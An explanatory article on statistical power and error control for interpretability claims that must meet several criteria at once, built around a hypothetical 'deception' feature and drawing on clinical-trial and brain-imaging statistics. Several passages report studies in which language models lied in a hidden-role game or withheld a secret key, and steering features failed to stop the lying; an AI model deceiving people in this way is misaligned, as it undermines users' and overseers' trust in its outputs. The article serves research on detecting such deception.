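# Statistical power and error control when interpretability claims must meet several criteria at once

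## What must be shown before a feature or circuit is said to do something?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to explain its behaviour. They typically claim that some part of a model does a particular job, such as that a direction in the model's activations represents deception or that a small group of components carries out addition. Safety researchers hope to use such claims to detect deception inside a model before it shows in the output. But the claims are easy to get wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods returned plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Partly for this reason, researchers now tend to ask for several kinds of evidence at once. Working out how this affects the chance of error requires some terms from interpretability and statistics.

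### Features, probes and circuits

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

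Researchers have often found single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, so much of the field works with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that someone claims stands for a concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation vector, the columns of D are the features, and z lists how strongly each feature is active, with nearly all entries zero. The SAE is trained without concept labels. Afterwards, a person or (more often) another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description of the feature.

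To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept, then collects labelled examples and trains a small classifier to predict the concept from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may never use that information.

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components, such as a set of attention heads and MLP blocks with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a task. To test a circuit or a feature, researchers usually ablate it, which means replacing its activation with a reference value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, and seeing what changes when the rest of the computation runs. They can also steer the model by turning a feature up or down.

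Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to call something a "feature". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. That definition requires two separate results to identify a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of a representation a feature and use evidence to settle what it means. Their usage is more convenient when that evidence is in dispute.

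Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the evidence they need, using refusal as an example. If some activations correlate with a model's refusals, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new jailbreaks. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs still stronger evidence.

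### A running example

Suppose a team trains an SAE on a chat model and finds a feature that is most active on texts about lying. An automatic labeller calls it "deception". Call it F. (F is hypothetical, and so are all the numbers attached to it below.) The team wants to say that F represents deception in this model, and it sets itself three criteria:

1. F is selective: it is active when the model answers deceptively and inactive otherwise.
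2. Ablating F reduces deceptive answers by more than ablating matched random directions does.
3. Both results hold across different wordings of the prompts and across datasets.

The second criterion includes random directions because damaging almost any part of a network changes its output somewhat. Li and Subramani (2026) take the same precaution with circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, comparing the accuracy lost by ablating a circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating a random set that has the same number of components of each type.

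A label alone is poor evidence of what a feature does. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models in a game where lying about a hidden role was the best way to win, and all of them lied at least once. Most of the SAE features labeled as related to deception did not activate during the lies. Turning more than 100 such features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying. These experiments were preliminary and used small samples, but they show that a label like F's can fail both of the first two criteria.

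Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) report a more favourable case in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. (A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that approximates what an MLP block computes.) They gave Qwen3-4B a secret key, told it to keep the key hidden, and then asked for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld the key, though many people would call that confidentiality. They traced 112 deception-related features by hand and steered the ten that occurred most often. Suppressing these ten turned every deceptive answer into a disclosure. Amplifying them made 21% of the non-deceptive answers deceptive, but it had the opposite effect on 50% of the deceptive answers, turning them into disclosures.

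Lim and colleagues compared the top ten features with 100 random groups of ten drawn from the rest of their feature dictionary. Since that dictionary is the list of 112 deception features, the comparison shows that the top ten do more than other deception candidates. Criterion 2 concerns random directions, not other deception candidates.

### Three meanings of "selective"

Papers use the word "selectivity" for at least three quantities, and a claim that does well on one can do badly on another.

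The oldest of the three comes from work on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe could score well by memorising words, so they built control tasks in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can solve such a task only by memorising. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging from ELMo, an early language model, a small neural-network probe and a linear probe had nearly the same accuracy on the real task (97.3% and 97.2%). On the control task, the neural-network probe reached 92.8% and the linear probe 71.2%, giving selectivities of 4.5 and 26.0 points.

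The measure is still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it with a ranking score instead of accuracy, and with random labels designed to detect probes that only recover a state's position in the chain of reasoning. The measure evaluates the probe and the representation together, so changing the probe changes the result even when the model stays the same.

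Activation selectivity is the degree to which a feature or neuron is active on its concept and inactive on everything else. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by how strongly they activate a neuron and scores how highly the sentences about the concept rank. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, measure a neuron's association with every concept on a list and define selectivity as one concept's share of the total. They cite Hewitt and Liang for the term, though the quantity is different. *ConceptTracer* (2026) uses a similar share and warns that it depends on the length of the list. A neuron equally associated with every concept scores 0.5 on a list of two and 0.05 on a list of twenty. Some papers use the word "specificity" instead, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports that in the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, randomly chosen SAE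 features respond more narrowly than randomly chosen neurons.

Intervention selectivity measures how well an edit avoids changing properties other than its target. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited the representation of one grammatical property in the language model BERT and used separately trained probes to check whether another property had changed. An edit is perfectly selective if the other property stays the same. Since doing nothing would also be perfectly selective, they also measured completeness, which is how thoroughly the edit changed its target. Every method they tried showed a tradeoff between the two. A footnote in the paper warns that this is not Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

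Newer work on circuits shows why this third sense matters. Li and Subramani extracted circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. The circuits were consistent. With one method of finding them, the components shared across a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's own circuit. For most tasks, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating the matched random set. Those two results alone would have looked like a success, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with that method and 5.4 with a second one.

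For F, criterion 1 means activation selectivity. F could pass by being active on lies and nothing else in the test set, even if ablating it also wrecks the model's ability to write fiction. If the team cares about that side effect, and a safety team probably should, it must add intervention selectivity as a fourth criterion.

### The framework of Barez and colleagues

The most developed recent list of what to check is the one in the survey by Barez and colleagues. It has five dimensions:

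- attribution faithfulness: whether the importance scores a method assigns to components match the effects of actually intervening on them
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified components account for
- stability: whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as the random seed, small changes of settings, or a paraphrase of the prompt
- causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
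- human interpretability: whether people understand the explanation and can use it

Four of the formulas directly concern F. M is a score for the behaviour, here the share of deceptive answers. A component's effect is M for the intact model minus M after the component is ablated.

- Necessity = 1 − (M after ablating the component) / (M for the intact model)
- Sufficiency = (M after replacing everything except the component) / (M for the intact model)
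- Specificity = (size of the effect on the target behaviour) / (sum of the sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours)
- Paraphrase consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across paraphrases) / (mean of the squared effect across paraphrases), averaged over prompts

Invented numbers show how these scores behave. Suppose the intact model deceives on 60% of the test prompts and the model without F on 45%. Necessity is 1 − 45/60 = 0.25. If F alone, with everything else replaced, yields 6% deceptive answers, sufficiency is 6/60 = 0.10. If ablating F also shifts refusals by 3 points and storytelling by 2, specificity is 15/(15 + 3 + 2) = 0.75. If sarcasm is then added to the control behaviours and shifts by 10 points, specificity drops to 15/(15 + 3 + 2 + 10) = 0.5 although the model has not changed, which is the same weakness the concept lists above have.

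Paraphrase consistency doesn't depend on the overall size or direction of an effect. If ablating F cuts deception by 30, 20, 10 and 0 points on four wordings of a prompt, the score is 1 − 125/350, or about 0.64. But a cut of a tenth of a point on every wording scores 1, and so does a uniform *increase* in deception. A high score means little unless the team has also shown that there is an effect, in the right direction and large enough to matter.

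Papers define even "necessity" differently. The formula above does not include a comparison with random ablation. Barez and colleagues ask for one as a separate step, while Li and Subramani build it into the score. They subtract accuracy after ablating the circuit from accuracy after ablating a random set, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. If ablating random directions brings deception down from 60% to 58%, the same calculation gives F a necessity of (58 − 45)/60, or about 0.22, instead of 0.25. The two scores would differ much more in a model that random ablation affects more.

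The survey asks researchers to report all five dimensions, not only the favorable ones, and says that strong methods should do well on every one, but it does not define "well". It acknowledges that thresholds for success "may lack theoretical grounding" and will need empirical calibration, and that running all five evaluations could take too many resources for large studies. The framework also gives no joint error rate, so a reader who sees five good scores for F cannot tell from it how often a worthless feature would also get five good scores, or how often a real one would miss at least one of them.

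### One criterion as a statistical test

Error rates are easiest to see on one criterion, so we use the second, which requires that ablating F reduce deception more than ablating matched random directions does.

The null hypothesis is the possibility that the team hopes to rule out, which here is that ablating F reduces deception no more than ablating any other direction of the same size. The team ablates F and 99 matched random directions, one at a time, and ranks all 100 by how much deception falls. If the null hypothesis is true, F is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If two of the random directions reduce deception at least as much as F does, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03.

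That does not mean F has a 3% probability of being spurious. To calculate that probability, the team would also need to know how many of the features it might have tested are real, which is usually unknown.

Before looking at the data, the team decides to accept the claim if the p-value is 0.05 or less. If F has no special effect on deception but ranks in the top five by luck, the team accepts a false claim, which is a false positive. If F does drive deception but ranks ninth, the team fails to accept a true claim, which is a false negative.

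The level of a test is the highest false positive rate it is allowed to have, here 5%. The size is the highest rate it actually reaches, which can be lower. With 99 random directions and no ties, the size equals the level, because an ordinary direction ranks in the top five of 100 exactly 5% of the time. With 50 random directions, there are 51 places. Second place gives a p-value of 2/51, about 0.039, and third place gives about 0.059, which is above 0.05. The team therefore accepts a claim only when the direction ranks first or second, and the size is 3.9%. With ten random directions, even first place gives 1/11, about 0.09, so the test never accepts any claim, true or false.

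The same arithmetic can be used to check published results. Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for their top ten features against 100 control groups, and for their two central features against 28 control pairs. Ranking alone cannot produce p-values that small, because the minimum is 1/101 (about 0.01) in the first comparison and 1/29 (about 0.034) in the second. The reported values must come from some other calculation, such as fitting a bell curve to the controls, and their validity depends on that calculation's assumptions.

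Power is the probability that the test accepts a true claim, and it depends on the size of the true effect and how noisy the measurement is. Suppose, for example, that random directions reduce deception by 2 percentage points on average, that their results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that F's measured effect varies around its true value by the same amount. With enough random directions to estimate their distribution accurately, a test at the 5% level accepts the claim about F if its measured effect exceeds about 5.3 points. If F's true effect is 7 points, the power is about 80%. If it is 5 points, which is still more than double the random average, the power is only about 44%.

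The choice of null hypothesis matters as much as the threshold. Beating random directions inside a trained network shows that F stands out there, but the team's procedure might still report a feature in a network with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for testing this too, by running the whole analysis on a computational null, such as the same architecture with random weights. In its demonstration with a randomised BERT and 300 film reviews, some of the network's activation patterns had a statistically significant correlation with whether a review was positive before correction for multiple comparisons.

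### More than one criterion

Claims like the one about F require every criterion to hold, but the statistical tests used to support them do not always require this. Knauer and Rodner looked for neurons in TabPFN, a model for tabular data, that are both salient (strongly associated with a medical concept) and selective for that concept. They computed a p-value for each property, took the smaller one, and multiplied it by twice the number of neurons times the number of concepts to allow for the size of the search. This rule lets a neuron pass on one property alone, and that property can only be selectivity. The saliency p-value is a rank among the neurons, so it is never smaller than one divided by their number, and the multiplication always raises it above 1. They acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides significance. Two of their four best neuron–concept pairs passed, and for both,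 the test supports the claim of selectivity, while the claim of saliency rests on the raw score.

To claim that F meets every criterion, the team needs a rule that accepts the claim only if each component test rejects its own null hypothesis. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Averaging the scores, or requiring only most of the criteria, would support a weaker claim. Adding a criterion can make the team less likely to accept a false claim about F, but also less likely to accept a true one.

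## Does requiring every criterion call for a stricter threshold on each?

If a team accepts the claim about F only when all three tests pass, it can run each test at the 5% level, and the false positive rate of the joint claim will still be at most 5%. The team doesn't need to follow the usual advice for running several tests, which is to make each one stricter, for instance by dividing 0.05 by three and requiring a p-value below about 0.017 every time.

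Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, worked this out for quality control. His example was upholstery fabric. An American industry standard set nine requirements for it, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds, limits on shrinkage, and resistance to fire. Berger's rule was to test each requirement separately and accept the fabric only if it passed every test. He doubted that such a simple rule was new, but he had not found it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control.

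### The rule and its proof

Suppose there are K criteria. Each has its own null hypothesis, which is that the candidate fails that criterion. The null hypothesis of the joint claim is that the candidate fails at least one:

- Null: criterion 1 fails, or criterion 2 fails, ..., or criterion K fails
- Alternative: criterion 1 holds, and criterion 2 holds, ..., and criterion K holds

The joint null is the union of the component nulls, and the joint alternative is the intersection of the component alternatives. The intersection-union test rejects the joint null only if every component test rejects its own null. This is the same as using the largest of the K p-values as the p-value for the joint claim.

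The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the claim is false. Then the candidate fails at least one criterion, say criterion j. To be accepted, it has to pass every test, and test j is one of them. So

P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes test j) ≤ α,

where α is the level of each test. The first inequality holds because a candidate cannot pass every test without passing test j. The second is what it means for test j to have level α.

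The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent. The team can run all three on the same prompts and activations, which will make the results correlated, and the 5% ceiling still holds. Berger pointed out how convenient this is. Some of the nine fabric measurements are counts, others are continuous and several are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to write down, but the rule only requires a sound test for each. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, because nobody has a good joint model of how a feature's activations, ablation effects and sensitivity to wording vary together.

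If the component tests have different levels, the same proof shows that the combined test's false positive rate is at most the largest of those levels. Running two tests at 1% and the third at 5% therefore guarantees only that the combined rate is at most 5%.

### When the error rate reaches the ceiling

A ceiling of 5% would be less interesting if the true rate were always far below it, because the team could then loosen its thresholds. Berger's second theorem gives conditions under which the size of the joint test is exactly α:

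- Each criterion sets a one-sided standard, such as "the effect exceeds c".
- A candidate exactly at the standard passes that test with probability α.
- The chance of passing each test depends on the quantity it tests and not on the quantities the other criteria concern.
- As that quantity improves, the chance of passing approaches 1.

These are enough because a candidate can stay exactly at the standard for criterion 1 while getting better and better on all the others. Its chance of passing every test is at least α minus the sum of its chances of failing the other tests. As the candidate improves, those chances of failure shrink towards zero, so this lower bound approaches α. The argument doesn't need the tests to be independent either.

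The last condition can fail. The fabric standard allows at most 5% shrinkage and 2% stretching, and with a fixed amount of data even an ideal fabric can fail a test of whether it lies between two such limits. The same is true of the two one-sided tests procedure, an intersection-union test for showing that an effect is negligible. Suppose that two such tests are combined with a test of a third criterion, that all three tests are independent, and that no candidate can pass either of the first two more than 90% of the time. A candidate exactly at the standard for the third criterion then passes all three at most 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 4.05% of the time. The size can also fall short of α if the criteria overlap so much that no candidate can be borderline on one and comfortably meet the rest.

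Berger also adapted a 1952 result of Lehmann's. Under stronger assumptions, which independent one-sided t-tests satisfy, no rule with the same level accepts true claims more often than the intersection-union test, among rules that never turn a pass into a fail when the evidence gets stronger. So the team cannot expect to gain much by rearranging its thresholds, although the intersection-union test can still miss many true claims.

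### Two error rates for the same three tests

The following numbers are an illustration, not a published result. They assume three independent tests, each with exactly a 5% chance of passing a candidate that doesn't meet that test's criterion.

A feature G might be selective for lies and drive deception on the original prompts but not on other wordings. It would then meet the first two criteria and fail the third. If the first two effects are so strong that their tests are certain to detect them, the team accepts the claim about G with probability 1 × 1 × 0.05, or 5%. If each of those two tests has only an 80% chance of detecting its effect, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.2%.

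If a feature fails all three criteria, the team accepts it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one time in 8,000.

The second figure, one in 8,000, covers only the false claims that are easiest to catch, so it is not the false positive rate of the whole procedure. The claim "this feature meets all three criteria" is just as false for G as it is for the worthless feature, and the team doesn't know which kind of candidate it has. Near-misses also seem to be common in practice. For example, Li and Subramani's circuits mostly did well until they were tested for specificity.

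The smaller figure also depends heavily on the tests being independent. If the three test statistics are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the worthless feature passes about 0.5% of the time, forty times as often as under independence. If the tests always pass or fail together, the feature passes 5% of the time.

A team that trusted the smaller figure might decide its tests were needlessly strict and relax each threshold to 0.368, because 0.368³ is about 0.05. It would then accept G about 37% of the time.

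Adding criteria makes a candidate that meets none of them less likely to pass, but it doesn't lower the worst-case false positive rate. With ten independent tests at 5%, a candidate that meets none of the criteria passes all ten tests about once in ten trillion attempts, while one that meets nine can still pass 5% of the time. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, describe the same pattern for the intersection-union test, which is exact for any number of tests when one null is true and the other effects are real, but becomes more conservative as tests are added if two or more nulls are true. A tenth criterion is still useful for catching candidates that meet only the other nine.

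### Claims that at least one criterion holds

The advice to tighten thresholds comes from claims that need only one significant result. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether men and women differ in their attitudes to science and tests biology, chemistry and physics separately. If a difference in any one subject is enough, the null hypothesis is that there is no difference in any of them, and each test gives another chance to reject it by luck. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test. With three independent tests at 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The researcher has to lower each threshold to about 1.7% to bring that chance back to 5%.

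Hunter, Miratrix and Porter (2023), in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, put the chance of at least one false positive across five independent outcomes at 23%. They add that outcomes in real trials are usually correlated, which lowers that chance.

Rubin's invented p-values are 0.011 for biology, 0.979 for chemistry and 0.150 for physics. The researcher can claim a difference in at least one subject, because 0.011 is below 0.017. A claim of differences in all three would have a p-value of 0.979. Rubin argues that a claim about biology alone needs no correction, since only one test bears on it, and that researchers who tighten their thresholds and then make only such individual claims lose power for nothing. (His argument concerns the error rate for each hypothesis separately, so it doesn't license someone to run twenty tests and report only the winner.)

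A team that used 0.017 for each of F's criteria would make a similar mistake. Its conclusions would be valid, and it would accept G only 1.7% of the time, but it would miss more true claims than its stated 5% level requires.

The opposite mistake is more serious. Knauer and Rodner doubled the smaller of two p-values, which is a standard correction for a claim that at least one property holds. To test whether a neuron was both salient and selective, they would have needed to use the larger p-value without doubling it. With their correction for the size of the search, none of their neurons could have passed that test.

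Fisher's method of combining p-values can mislead in the same way. Its statistic, as Winkler and colleagues describe it, is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values, and it follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom if the tests are independent and every null is true. Suppose F gets p-values of 0.001 for selectivity, 0.001 for its causal effect and 0.20 for consistency. The statistic is −2 × (ln 0.001 + ln 0.001 + ln 0.20), or about 30.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.00003 with six degrees of freedom. The intersection-union test gives 0.20, so the team cannot accept the claim.

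Both numbers are correct, but Fisher's null hypothesis is that F fails all three criteria, and the first two results are strong evidence against that. Even if the p-value for consistency had been 1, the worst possible, Fisher's method would have returned about 0.0001. The method is useful for pooling evidence about a single question. If three laboratories ablated F on independent data and each got a p-value of 0.08, Fisher's method would give 0.019, which is reasonable evidence of an effect in at least one of the experiments.

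### The dispute over conjunctions in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers debated this question in the early 2000s. They often want to find regions that are active during both task A and task B, which they call a conjunction. In 1999, Karl Friston and colleagues introduced a test for this that became part of SPM, a widely used software package. At each point in the brain, the test took the weakest result across the tasks and calculated how likely a result at least that strong would be if none of the tasks had any effect there.

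The intersection-union test also uses the weakest result, so the two procedures are easy to confuse. But if three independent tasks all have no effect, the largest of their p-values falls below 0.368 in 5% of cases. Before any correction for the number of locations examined, a location with a p-value of 0.3 for every task would therefore pass the SPM test (0.3³ is 0.027), though few people would describe it as active in all three tasks.

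In *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) surveyed recent studies and found that researchers very often misread a significant result from the SPM test as evidence of activity in every task, when it only implied activity in one or more. They showed that a claim about every task requires each comparison to be significant by itself at the usual threshold, which is the intersection-union test. Their version doesn't need independent comparisons, which is useful when a study compares tasks A and B with the same baseline, because noise in the baseline then affects both results.

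Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Conjunction revisited*. They accepted that the old test did not control false positives for claims about every task, but objected that the replacement, although valid, was very conservative, especially when researchers also have to correct for testing many locations. They also thought that researchers seldom needed to show every effect. If several comparisons test for the same treatment, they argued, it is enough to show at least one effect. If the comparisons test for different things but u of them share some uninteresting effect, it is enough to show more than u effects. For instance, if two of four tasks involve pressing a button, button-pressing could explain activity in two tasks but not in three. The SPM developers changed the software to allow this intermediate test.

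By this point the two sides agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about which claim a researcher should want to make. That depends on the study. Friston and colleagues have a reasonable case when the comparisons are close to repetitions of each other. F's criteria differ more than that, so strong evidence that F is active on lies doesn't make up for missing evidence that F affects lying. A team could decide that it needs only two of the three criteria, but it would then have to state the weaker claim.

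The table below applies the rules to the same three p-values for F (0.001, 0.001 and 0.20). It uses formulas that Winkler and colleagues list, except for the smallest p-value, which it multiplies by three as a simple correction. Fisher's method and the squared and cubed p-values require independent tests.

| Claim | Rule | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|
| F meets at least one criterion | Fisher's method | 0.00003 |
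| F meets at least one criterion | smallest p-value × 3 | 0.003 |
| F meets at least one criterion | largest p-value cubed (the 1999 test) | 0.008 |
| F meets at least two criteria | largest p-value squared | 0.04 |
| F meets all three criteria | largest p-value | 0.20 |

Researchers are still trying to make the intermediate claims easier to establish. *A New Approach to Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging* (2025) looks for brain regions active in at least a chosen number of subjects, and makes the test less conservative by first removing many of the p-values that make it so.

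### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that each component test is valid. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it falls at or below any number c is at most c. This must hold in every situation the null covers, including the one where a false positive is most likely.

Interpretability experiments can easily violate this. Suppose the team writes 20 prompts, has a language model reword each of them ten times, and analyses the results as 200 independent observations. Rewordings of the same prompt tend to give similar results, so the p-values will be too small. If this raises the ablation test's false positive rate to 20%, the team could have up to a 20% chance of accepting a feature that fails only that criterion. Stricter tests of the other two criteria wouldn't help much, because the feature meets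 them.

A valid test of the wrong hypothesis causes the same problem. If the team tests only whether ablating F has any effect, F can pass almost every time even if it is no better than a random direction.

The team also has to fix its criteria before it sees the data. Suppose it measures F's selectivity against three different collections of honest text and reports whichever comparison comes out significant. If F is not selective against any of them and the comparisons are independent, the selectivity test has a false positive rate of 14.3%. The joint claim still requires every criterion, but any one of the three comparisons can satisfy the selectivity criterion, so the upper limit on the joint claim's false positive rate also rises to 14.3%.

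In *Familial inference*, Thompson, Forbes and colleagues (2023) used the ratio of sleeping to waking hours in 83 species of mammals to test whether a typical mammal spends as much time asleep as awake. A t-test of whether the mean ratio is one gave a p-value of 0.698, while a sign test of whether the median ratio is one gave 0.028. A researcher who chose between the tests after seeing the results could report a significant difference. Thompson and colleagues instead require the difference to hold for every average in a family that runs from the median to the mean, which makes the null hypothesis a union like the one for F. They found a probability of 0.633 that at least one of those averages equals one, so they did not claim a difference.

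Finally, the 5% ceiling applies only if the team chooses the feature before testing it. If the team picks the best performer among thousands of features, it has to repeat all three tests on data it didn't use in the search for the ceiling to apply.

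## How many true claims are lost when every criterion must be met?

Suppose F is selective for lies, drives deception, and does both under every wording. The team tests each criterion at the 5% level, and each test has 80% power, a common target. If the tests are independent, the team accepts the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so it misses this true claim about half the time. With five such tests, the probability of acceptance falls to 33%.

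Joint power is the probability that a true claim passes every required test. Hunter and colleagues call this "complete power" and distinguish it from individual power, the probability that one test detects one effect. They note that most studies plan for individual power by default. A researcher who needs to detect effects on most or all outcomes may then have much less power than expected.

Numbers below without a named source are worked examples, not published results. They assume one-sided tests at the 5% level with normally distributed test statistics.

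### Bounds and the effect of correlation

Multiplying the separate powers is only correct if the tests are independent. Without that assumption, the probability of failing at least one test is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. For three tests at 80% power, that sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so joint power is at least 40%. It is at most 80%, because the claim has to pass each test. In general,

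1 − (sum of the failure probabilities) ≤ joint power ≤ smallest separate power.

Joint power is lowest when no two tests ever fail together and highest when they always fail together. For five tests with 80% power each, it can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, which is too wide a range to plan with.

To narrow it, the team needs to know how the test statistics vary together. If they are jointly normal,

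joint power = P(Z₁ > 1.645 − d₁√n, ..., Z_K > 1.645 − d_K√n).

Here n is the number of independent samples, and the Zs are standard normal variables with the same correlations as the test statistics. The standardised effect d is how far a measurement exceeds the criterion's standard on average, divided by the measurement's standard deviation. For example, if ablating F reduces deception by an average of 5 points more than ablating random directions, and this difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts, d is 0.5.

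*Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* uses the same kind of calculation for trials that randomise whole groups of people, such as clinics, where n is the number of groups. Likewise, a team that rewords each of 20 prompts ten times should use 20 for n, not 200.

Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues (2007), in *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, calculated joint power for drug trials in which each test has 80% power and every pair of test statistics has the same correlation:

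| Correlation | Two tests | Three tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 55% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 61% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 69% | 66% |

They used a stricter significance level than 5%, but this doesn't affect the table, because a test with 80% power has its threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the expected value of its statistic at any significance level.

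Positive correlation helps, but not a lot unless it is strong. Even at 0.8, three tests lose 11 points relative to one.

### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

The correlation in that table is between the noise in different tests of the same candidate. If the team happens to draw prompts on which F looks unusually selective, F's causal effect may also look unusually large. When two statistics are averages over the same prompts, their correlation equals the correlation between the two measurements across individual prompts. If the team uses separate prompts for each test, the correlation is zero.

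A separate correlation is between meeting one criterion and meeting another. For instance, features that are selective for a concept might also tend to affect the corresponding behaviour. This correlation influences how many candidates meet all the criteria, but not how likely the team is to recognise one that does.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and each of three criteria holds for 100 of them. If the criteria are unrelated across features, only one feature meets all three on average. If all three criteria hold for the same 100 features, 100 meet all three. In both cases, if the team tests the criteria on separate prompts with 80% power each, it has a 51% chance of accepting each feature that meets all three. It should therefore expect to find about 0.5 of these features in the first case and 51 in the second. If the team shares prompts between the tests, and that gives the test statistics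 a correlation of 0.5, the expected numbers rise to about 0.6 and 61.

A scatterplot of selectivity against causal effect for many features therefore doesn't give the noise correlation needed to calculate joint power. It mostly reflects real differences between features, plus some measurement noise. To estimate the noise correlation for F, the team can resample its prompts many times, recalculate all of F's test statistics each time, and calculate their correlations across the resamples.

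The distinction also matters when deciding whether a criterion is redundant. Offen and colleagues suggest that endpoints with a correlation above 0.9 probably measure the same thing, so a trial could use just one or combine them. For features, a high correlation between test statistics may only mean that the tests used the same prompts. Many features that meet the first criterion could still fail the second.

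### How much more data joint power takes

A team can recover the lost power by collecting more data. For a one-sided test of an average, the required number of samples is approximately

n = ((z_α + z_power) / d)²,

where z_α is 1.645 at the 5% level and z_power is the point on the standard normal distribution that has the desired power below it. For 80% power, z_power is 0.842. With d = 0.5, this gives (2.487/0.5)², or about 25 prompts. (A t-test needs a couple more, because it also has to estimate the standard deviation.)

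If three independent tests are equally hard, each needs a power of 0.8^(1/3), or 92.8%, for their joint power to be 80%. The corresponding z_power is 1.463, so the formula gives (3.108/0.5)², or about 39 prompts, which is 56% more than for a single test. This percentage doesn't depend on d, because d cancels in the ratio of the two sample sizes.

| Number of independent tests | Power needed on each | Samples on each, relative to one test | Samples if d = 0.5 |
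|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.00 | 25 |
| 2 | 89.4% | 1.36 | 34 |
| 3 | 92.8% | 1.56 | 39 |
| 5 | 95.6% | 1.82 | 45 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 2.16 | 54 |

Each added criterion increases the data needed per test by less than the one before. With ten criteria, each test needs a little more than twice the data that a single criterion would. The total depends on whether the tests can share a sample. If each of three tests needs its own 39 prompts, the team needs 117 altogether, compared with 25 for one criterion.

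Offen and colleagues give slightly smaller multipliers for trials because they test each endpoint at the one-sided 2.5% level. A stricter level already requires a larger sample, so the same gain in power takes a smaller proportional increase in sample size. For three endpoints, their multiplier is 1.49 for independent tests, 1.39 at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.27 at 0.8. A team that doesn't know the correlation between its tests can plan for independence, and will collect somewhat more data than it needs if the true correlation is positive.

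### The weakest criterion

In practice, some criteria are usually harder to meet than others. Suppose F's standardised effects are 0.5 for selectivity, 0.5 for its causal effect and 0.2 for consistency, and the team has 100 samples for each test. The first two tests each have a power above 99.9%. The third has a power of 64%, so the power of the joint test is also 64%.

Correlation between the tests hardly matters here, because the first two almost never fail, so the upper and lower bounds on joint power are both about 64%. Doubling the data for those two tests would barely raise joint power. Similarly, in the earlier example, the ablation test detected a 5-point effect 44% of the time, so joint power cannot exceed 44% however good the other tests are.

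This changes how a team should divide a fixed budget. With 300 samples in total, each usable for only one test, three possible divisions are:

| Samples per test | Power of each test | Joint power |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | over 99.9%, over 99.9%, 64% | 64% |
| 36, 36, 228 | about 91% each | 76% |
| 54, 54, 192 | 98%, 98%, 87% | 83% |

The second row makes the powers nearly equal. Giving the easy tests somewhat more samples than equal power requires is better, because an extra sample raises power faster on an easy test than on a hard one. The third row is approximately the best possible division. The team has to choose the division before it sees the test data, using pilot data or the smallest effects it would consider important.

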